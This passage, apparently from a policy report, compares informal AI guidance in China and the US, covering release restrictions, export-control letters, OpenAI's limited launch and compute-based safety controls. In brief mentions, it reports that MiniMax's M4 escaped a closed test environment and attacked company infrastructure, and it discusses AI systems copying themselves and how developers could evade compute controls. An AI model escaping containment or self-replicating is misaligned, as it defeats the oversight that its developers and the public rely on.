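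Other Chinese developers tightened their releases in the same weeks. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax held back some abilities from the public version of its 2.7-trillion-parameter M4 model and is offering them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions. MiniMax's own tests had found that M4 could escape from a closed test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. Ma also reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have announced new restrictions. A researcher quoted in the article calls the changes "self-initiated". The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, which would have little reason to mention an official instruction if there had been one.

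### Private instructions to developers

Several reports from 2026 describe officials speaking privately to AI developers. The reports vary widely in quality, and not all describe an instruction.

| Subject | What officials reportedly did | Evidence that they did it | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Required leading AI staff to get permission to go abroad | Fairly good: several unnamed people, over several months | Probably complied, since officials control exits |
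| Overseas access and open weights | Discussed limits on the most advanced models | Good for the meetings, none for an instruction | Kept publishing weights through the summer |
| Investors | Discussed restricting who may fund start-ups | Weak: one unnamed person | Unknown |
| Training chips | Encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips (2025) | Fairly good: three unnamed people | Tried, then went back to Nvidia |
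| Contact with US officials | Nothing that anyone has reported directly | Very weak: inferred from declined meetings | Declined the meetings |

Travel controls on leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek date from early 2026, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of a September Bloomberg report. By September, officials had begun telling some specialists that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials can enforce these instructions at the border without the company's help, as they can the customs block on Nvidia's H200 chips. Researchers can avoid them by leaving early, and Bloomberg suggests that ambitious ones may have to choose between staying in China and moving abroad at the start of their careers.

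The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, describes meetings over the previous month between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Three people confirmed the meetings. Two of them said participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models, which might apply only to future models. One said officials had also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as offences under the national security law. The state planning agency also attended, which suggests that the government took the idea seriously.

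The companies don't seem to have acted on these discussions immediately. In mid-August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases had continued and that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable, so developers could find support in it for either course. While officials remained undecided, companies had nothing definite to comply with, and stopping releases early would have lost them users to competitors.

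**Training chips.** The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Trying to comply delayed the model, and officials seem to have tolerated the switch to Nvidia. They had little choice if they also wanted DeepSeek to remain a leading developer, much as they had to waive the equipment rule for advanced chip plants.

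*Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) describes companies declining to meet a visiting American delegation in July 2026. Observers saw this as part of a new official approach to technology diplomacy, but the companies had their own reasons to stay away. The US was then accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using the models of Anthropic, an American developer.

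Some pressure on developers was formal and public. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. The order makes any private advice about foreign buyers much more persuasive, because founders now know that officials will reverse a finished deal. In early June the authorities also issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Three people told Reuters that Chinese officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

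### From guidance to law

An amendment that took effect in January 2026 added the first AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law. They call for the state to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. The amendment gives ministries a firmer legal basis for future rules, but it sets no test or limit for developers to meet, so it has probably changed little inside companies so far.

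China still has no general AI law. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not submit one in either year. In July 2026 the state planning agency said it would speed up the work, according to Merits & Tree, and it repeated the promise in November. Meanwhile, regulators have extended the filing system one type of service at a time. Interim measures on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026, and by the end of October the Cyberspace Administration had accepted a filing for such a service.

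Open-weight models may be the next to face controls. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three levels of control, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive models off the public market or inside China. The proposal came from a discussion and is not binding, but MiniMax's decision to reserve some of M4's abilities for domestic institutions already resembles the strictest level.

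The commerce ministry moved faster than the legislature, proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, about three months after reports of its meetings with developers. The list includes some technologies that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. These controls are much milder than the limits on overseas access that officials discussed in the summer, so a company that cut off its foreign customers in July would have lost revenue unnecessarily.

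A draft normally has no force, but this one came with a requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, as the newsletter ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The ministry can therefore see who plans to send what abroad before it settles the rules, and a developer that expects to need a licence later has good reason to register accurately now.

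The exemption for public technology could work against the ministry's aims. If it covers whatever is public on the day the list takes effect, developers could avoid licensing by publishing their weights and papers before then. This would give them a reason to speed up the release of the models that officials worry about most.

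## Voluntary testing and unpublished letters in the United States

American developers don't need a filing number to open a chatbot to the public, and no federal statute lets officials require one. Yet in June 2026 the US government got two leading American developers to hold back their strongest models. It sent Anthropic a legally binding letter, and two weeks later it simply asked OpenAI. OpenAI complied, so informal guidance can be binding in practice even where companies can sue the government and reporters can criticise it.

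### A framework that developers may decline

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models are "covered frontier models". The agency makes that decision with a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Other agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can:

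- ask whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners";
- choose those partners, who get the model early, together with officials.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 60 days.

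Some in the administration wanted a mandatory scheme. According to one source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, secured both the voluntary wording and the 30-day limit. The legal site Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress. Chinese ministries face a similar limit. They cannot create permits by departmental rule, and they call their own procedure a filing.

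Early readers expected little from the order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had little interest in regulating the industry. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is what a mandatory scheme would need.

Officials finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text a month later. In the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says the administration has not disclosed which companies take part or what legal authority it relies on. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds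 All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". By contrast, Chinese start-ups can look up how many test answers their chatbots may get wrong.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The government's strongest lever over developers comes from export law. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it works as follows:

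1. Officials decide that some of a company's exports carry a particular risk, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service.
2. They write to the company and name the products and the customers or destinations.
3. From then on the company needs a licence for those exports, and it risks civil and criminal penalties if it goes ahead without one.
4. The company can apply for a licence, which the State, Defense and Energy departments help to review.
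5. Officials can later relax the letter, withdraw it or publish a rule that covers every exporter.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such unpublished letters about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, often before broader public restrictions.

A letter of this kind is as private as Chinese window guidance, but unlike that guidance it is legally binding, because a published regulation empowers officials to send it. It therefore falls outside the definition of informal guidance used here. It still matters as a threat, since a company that turns down an informal request may receive a letter next.

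On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The letter applied to no other chipmaker, and no published rule had changed. Six days later Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. The charge came to $4.5 billion, and Nvidia said it had also been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

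### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

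Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the letter named a legal ground without giving evidence for it.

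Anthropic's staff began negotiating in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which records Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department then dropped all the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. DW reports that Lutnick attributed this decision to Anthropic's commitments, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Officials had used a compulsory letter to obtain the kind of cooperation that the executive order calls voluntary.

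### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

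OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 companies got GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default" but was the strongest path to broader availability. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July.

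This is better evidence of binding guidance than almost anything from China, because the company said publicly what it would have preferred. The company also launched two days after a source told Axios that officials had given the go-ahead, as one would expect if the request had delayed the launch.

In the model from the first section, compliance cost OpenAI 13 days of full sales. If refusing risked a 30-day ban, and a day of sales was worth the same throughout, complying had the lower expected cost if OpenAI put the chance of a ban above 43%. For a 90-day ban, the threshold is 14%. When OpenAI had to decide, nobody knew how long Anthropic's models would stay offline, so a long ban must have looked possible. The 13-day figure is also too high, since OpenAI was already selling to its first partners.

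The Anthropic letter probably explains only part of this. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so the talks began before the letter, and it had thought it might have to stagger the release. The letter more likely explains why OpenAI accepted terms much stricter than it had expected. Alibaba's record fine gave China's market regulator similar leverage when it called in 34 other platforms three days later.

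### Is this licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare. Conner had made the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now sets the standards that top models must meet, decides who gets them early and influences when the public does. Conner writes that, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 appeared.

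Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, came close to confirming the threat in July, when he told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global (2026)).

After Axios reported the approval of OpenAI's GPT 5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI also called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's letter came after its models were already on sale and in response to a reported security problem, so it looks more like a product recall than a refusal of permission. A developer that ignored the framework would break no law unless a letter followed. The Congressional Research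 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists developers declining to take part as one way the order could leave gaps.

Conner is right about June, when OpenAI waited for officials to finish testing and let them approve its customers, much as a licence applicant would. But the evidence covers one launch and a delay of less than two weeks, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it has held back any model since August. If a developer released a covered model without asking and received no letter, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

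Comparing the American system to licensing also makes it look better than it is in one respect, because a licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and judicial review.

### Who receives each measure and how they could avoid it

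| Measure | Recipients | Lever | What officials can check | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 letter, April 2025 | Nvidia | Penalties for unlicensed exports | Declared shipments | Weaker chips, smuggling |
| Anthropic letter, June 2026 | Anthropic | Penalties for unlicensed access | Whether the models are online | Few |
| GPT-5.6 request, June 2026 | OpenAI | The prospect of a similar letter | Who has access | Use inside the company |
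| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | Developers of top closed models | The prospect of a similar letter | Releases, and earlier work only if developers share it | Use inside the company |
| Chip guidance, 31 May 2026 | All exporters | Penalties under existing rules | Who owns the buyer, with difficulty | Renting chips from others |

The letters and the request each went to one company, and officials could see within hours whether it had complied. By contrast, BIS's reminder that chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences was public, and it mainly explained how officials would apply existing rules, as China's antitrust guidelines for platforms did. It probably had some effect on careful exporters who had been unsure of the rules. But a Chinese company that could no longer buy chips for its Malaysian subsidiary could still rent them from a Malaysian owner, until BIS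 restricted that too in November.

Like China's filing system, the framework is tied to a model's release. If a developer trains a model with far stronger hacking abilities and uses it only internally, there is no release date from which to count back 30 days. The developer may still ask whether the model is covered, but it has little reason to.

### Courts, investors, Congress and the press

The only known suit against the Anthropic letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued among other things that the letter exceeded the government's statutory powers. Mayer Brown's analysis supplies reasons to take that seriously:

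- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.
- BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software is not an export.
- A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which it would hardly need if it already had that power.
- The military intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

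No judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available again. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts seldom decide a case that fast. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, which limits the arguments a company can make.

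Anthropic did go to court over a separate measure, the Pentagon's decision in February to label it a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless". But a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A Chinese company would struggle to win even a ruling like the federal judge's against its defence ministry. Still, that ruling took about six months, and few developers would hold a model back that long to find out whether a request was lawful.

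Company disclosure makes government instructions public faster. Nvidia's shareholders learned of the H20 letter within a week, because a listed company must tell investors about a loss of that size. Alibaba and Tencent are listed too, but cancelling chip orders produces no comparable charge, so the public knows of their instructions only through unnamed sources. Anthropic was privately held in June and had no such duty, but it announced the order itself because it could hardly switch off two models without telling its customers why.

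Members of Congress from both parties questioned the method. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Commerce six days after the withdrawal. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler told the committee that Commerce's letter had needed no review by other departments. The models were already available again by then, so the hearing changed nothing for Anthropic, but officials had to defend the letter in public.

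Reporters had copies of Lutnick's letter within days. Outsiders could compare its wording with the law it cited and find the weak points, which nobody can do with a phone call from a Chinese regulator. This gives American officials a reason to prefer requests to letters, because a request creates no document for a lawyer to challenge. Requests work as long as developers expect a letter if they refuse.

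## How far guidance could carry compute-based safety controls

Officials in China and the United States have mostly put informal pressure on companies when something changes hands, such as when a chip crosses a border or a model goes on sale. Compute-based safety controls would also have to cover the stage in between, when a developer trains a model in a data centre. The table lists five such controls, the levers Chinese officials already have for each, and the most likely ways to evade each control.

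| Control | What it needs | Lever in China | Who could check | Way around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of training runs above a FLOP threshold | An honest count from each developer | The filing a public chatbot needs | Cyberspace Administration | Splitting a run, or undercounting |
| Customer checks by compute providers | The identity and owner of each large customer | Telecommunications licences, state ownership of some providers | Industry ministry | Shell companies, several providers |
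| Register of large chip clusters | Location, owner and number of chips | Land, grid connections, state funding | Local governments, power companies | Many small sites, sites abroad |
| Safety tests before more compute | An agreed test and an independent tester | Import approvals for Nvidia chips | State-affiliated test institutes | Chips already owned, Chinese chips |
| Cap or pause on a training run | Knowledge of the run while it is under way | Only threats to the developer's other business | Nobody at present | Continuing under another name |

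### FLOP thresholds in law and in proposals

A reporting duty or a cap needs a number that separates large runs from ordinary ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare a quantity, such as the FLOP used in training, with a fixed value, and companies that exceed it face more scrutiny.

Training compute is a convenient basis for safety controls because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets very strict limits in FLOP, though it would prefer to limit what the trained systems can do.

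| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Chinese export list | 10^26 FLOP, as one of three alternative tests | Licence to transfer the technology abroad | Draft, October 2026 |

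China's compute threshold is new. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that Chinese scholars had already called for such thresholds, but developers filing chatbots never had to report how much compute they had used. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft list of controlled technologies. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model falls under the restrictions if it took at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable.

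Three Chinese models already exceed two trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The exemption for public technology covers the open versions of Kimi and Qwen but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

The threshold applies when a company transfers technology abroad, for example by licensing a model to a foreign company or installing it on a foreign customer's servers. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it only in China without triggering the rule. But to apply the threshold, the ministry has to learn how to count a model's FLOP, which is most of what a reporting system for training runs would require.

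### What an import quota limits

Suppose that an H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of that speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and a run takes

*t* = *F* / (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds,

where *F* is the size of the run in FLOP and *N* is the number of chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

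ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly that many H200s in 2026, while 200,000 is about the most that Beijing was reportedly ready to allow for all companies together. The other rows of the table are hypothetical and assume that Chinese chips run at half the H200's speed with 30% utilisation, and that slow connections between sites also cut utilisation to 30%.

| Hardware | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
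|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 H200s and 30,000 Chinese chips | 14 days | 136 days |
| 40,000 H200s spread over four sites | 10 days | 96 days |
| 50,000 H200s rented abroad | 6 days | 58 days |
| 200,000 H200s | 1.4 days | 14 days |

The quota limits how many new H200s enter the country lawfully, and therefore how fast a company can train on those chips alone. It doesn't cap the size of a training run. A company with 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP by training for ten months, though few would, since competitors would release better models in the meantime.

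The quota also doesn't cover any other source of compute in the table. A company can add Chinese chips, rent foreign ones where US rules still allow it, or pool its hardware with a partner's. Spreading a large model's training across sites used to be impractical, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that better methods have made it more feasible.

A quota also applies regardless of what the chips are used for. It restricts a company that wants 10,000 H200s to recommend videos as much as one that wants to train a model able to write malware. As a safety measure, it would mostly slow training runs, giving officials more time to notice them.

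### Reporting large training runs

One reason guidance suits a reporting duty is that few companies would receive it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. Officials could easily contact each of them directly. To comply, each company would have to file a form and accept the risk that the reported figure leaks to a competitor.

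Chinese developers have recently shown that they will complete such paperwork quickly. The commerce ministry's registration form for exports of the listed technologies covers the two parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Six days after the requirement took effect, a social media account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But registration was a formal duty, which the ministry's published answers to reporters based on two articles of the Foreign Trade Law, and both companies needed it for their business abroad. They would get nothing in return for complying with a request to report a training run for a model that stays in-house.

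The filing procedure would be the obvious way to apply compute-based controls domestically. The Cyberspace Administration could have its local offices ask every applicant how many FLOP it used in training, as part of the private advice they already give. But the offices would get the figure only after training had finished, and a developer that used its model only internally would never have to report it.

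Officials would also struggle to verify the number. None of the regimes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined has an independent technical means of checking reported compute. Chip purchases give only an upper bound. With the assumptions above, 10,000 H200s can perform at most about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so officials could tell that a higher figure was wrong if the developer owned no other chips. They could not rule out a report of 5 × 10^24, because the chips could have spent most of the period answering users' questions.

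A developer can also stay under a threshold lawfully. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that other researchers identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a first model and 5 × 10^25 to expand it. Each run is below 10^26, but the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total. A reporting rule that counts cumulative compute would catch this, but guidance given in a hurried phone call about "training runs" probably would not.

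Compute used after training is harder to cover. The thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* trigger duties based only on training compute. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws would become less effective as developers turned to reasoning models, which use more compute on each answer. Caputo thought China might cope better than other countries because its algorithm registry has made officials used to tracking many systems. That may be so, but a registry relies on what companies declare, which is the weak point here.

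### Registers and customer checks

A data centre is easier to find than a training run. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and the owner must apply for land and a grid connection. Officials could require the owner to enter the data centre in a national register before approving either. Power companies could later check the entry against the site's electricity use, though many factories use as much power.

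The revoked US order shows how easily such a register can be set too high. It required reports on clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second and fast internal networks. A cluster of 10,000 H200s reaches only 10^19, so its owner could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days without having to report the cluster. To include every cluster that could finish such a run within a year, the limit would have to be

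10^26 / (0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 8 × 10^18

operations a second, which is about 8,000 H200s. For runs of 10^25 FLOP it would be about 800.

A lower reporting limit covers more owners, which makes informal guidance less suitable for the register. Large cloud companies and state-owned telecom operators would register if asked, but a property developer that has bought 800 second-hand chips may never hear of the request. Distributed training adds to the difficulty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models training runs spread across sites below a proposed reporting limit of 16 H100s, the H200's predecessor.

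Local governments that have invested in data centres would be awkward enforcers here too. They would have little objection to a list, but they would have a reason to keep it incomplete if they expected officials to use it to restrict customers.

A domestic register would not cover computing centres abroad, which Chinese policy currently encourages. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes a draft export list that covers technology for large computing clusters. But Xinhua reports that Chinese companies building and running their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences, approved almost as soon as they apply. The ministry would at least have a record of the technology that goes into these centres.

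Customer checks would cover developers that rent compute. A provider already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and it could ask who owns the customer. Chinese companies need a telecommunications licence to rent out data-centre capacity, which gives the industry ministry repeated leverage over them. Washington's November 2026 rule, which makes foreign data centres check their customers' ownership, provides a template.

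Besides checking identities, providers could monitor their clusters for signs that an AI system is copying itself without permission and cut off its hardware if they find any, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Providers have their own reason to do this, because a runaway system would use computing power that nobody pays for.

A cloud provider has less reason to turn away a paying customer when it sees only part of a training run. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 chips from each of five providers for 290 days. At an illustrative two dollars per chip-hour, each provider earns about $28 million and sees only a fifth of the run. Customer checks would also do nothing about Alibaba or Tencent, which own their data centres and would be checking themselves.

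### Safety tests before more compute

Officials could make a company's next batch of chips conditional on safety tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar condition for countries, which would have to join a frontier regulation scheme to get the newest chips. China already has the necessary procedure. Companies that wanted H200s in 2026 had to state how many they needed and why a Chinese chip would not do, and officials could also have asked about their models' dangerous abilities.

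Control over chip imports would give the state strong but temporary leverage. In the autumn an H200 sold for several times its official price on the unofficial market, so permission to import 10,000 was worth billions of yuan. Testing a model costs far less, so the threat of delay alone would probably have persuaded most applicants to hand over test results.

But the approval gives officials leverage only while foreign chips are available and better than Chinese ones. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, at least for now. A developer can also train on the chips it already has, and every improvement in domestic chips makes the import licence less important. To keep their leverage, officials would have to require approval for Chinese chips too, which would mean restricting sales by the industry they have been trying to build up.

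A formal rule might provide part of the testing procedure. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they start. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that some high-risk projects need a further expert review. Institutions may pay an outside centre for either review, but the same centre can't do both. The newsletter also reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tested 15 code-writing models in 2025, is exploring setting up such a centre.

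The measures make institutions mainly responsible for reviewing themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, and the details will depend on standards that are still to come. Developers have disclosed little so far. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

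The larger uncertainty is how guidance would work when a model fails a safety test. Filing works because a developer whose chatbot gives the wrong political answers can retrain it and lose only a few weeks. But a model that is good at finding software flaws is usually good at programming in general, so officials who withheld chips over that ability would be penalizing a company for building a capable model.

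### Capping or pausing a run

A pause would be the hardest control to achieve through guidance, because it has the highest cost of compliance, *C*. Idle hardware is the smallest part of that cost. If 10,000 H200s cost $250 million and lose a fifth of their value in a year, a 60-day pause wastes about $8 million, and the owner can avoid even that by using the chips to serve customers. But the developer can't regain its position relative to companies that kept training.

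The food delivery platforms had the same collective action problem with their subsidies. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 20 companies, including MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI from China, promised not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they could not reduce. The pledge also required each company to publish a safety framework, which those three and several of the Western signatories have not done.

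Officials in China could deal with the domestic race by speaking to every large developer at once, but they would still need to know when a training run was under way. With 200,000 H200s, a developer passes 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours, so monthly inspections could miss the run. With 10,000, it takes 29 days. A cap is therefore easier to enforce when clusters are small, and the import quota would help indirectly by limiting their size.

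Confirming that a training run has stopped is also hard, because a data centre draws power whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. A developer could also resume the run as "fine-tuning" or "research", and officials who had given the instruction by phone would have no written text to hold it to. They could cut the electricity, but that would also stop every other service in the building.

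The chance of detecting evasion (*q* in the first section) is low, so how much leverage officials have hardly matters. A pause might hold for a few weeks while executives worked out how serious officials were, but I wouldn't expect it to last six months without inspectors on site.

### The case for using guidance anyway

The main alternative to guidance is a law, and China doesn't have one coming soon. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified AI law, which would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

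Officials can act much faster through guidance. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments early in 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises over data security. These organisations find it hardest to refuse, so the episode is better evidence of how fast guidance can work than of how binding it is.

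Thresholds also need frequent revision. The compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If a regulator sets a threshold at the size of the largest run and never changes it, two years later the threshold covers runs one-sixteenth the size of the largest. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let runs below it produce more capable models. Regulators can revise guidance to follow both trends without a legislative vote, but a well-drafted law can also allow this. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the Act's FLOP threshold.

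Guidance can also serve as a trial for a later rule. The filing checklist began as a technical document with no legal force and became a national standard. Similarly, a list of clusters that companies compiled at the industry ministry's request could become a statutory register. Zhang and colleagues think regulators should go further and require the largest developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a published policy on them.

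### Does chip guidance predict safety guidance?

Chinese officials kept companies from buying chips they badly wanted, but might not be able to keep them from training dangerous models. The strongest reason for doubt is that the chip instructions served an industrial policy, since every cancelled Nvidia order was a potential sale for a Chinese chipmaker. Officials even wanted companies to reserve their scarce H200s for training, the activity that a safety limit would restrict.

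A safety limit would have no domestic beneficiary of that kind. It would hurt the developers that officials want to catch up with American ones, and the local governments that have paid for data centres. Officials have tended to give way in such cases, as when they waived the equipment rule for advanced chip plants and let DeepSeek go back to Nvidia chips for training.

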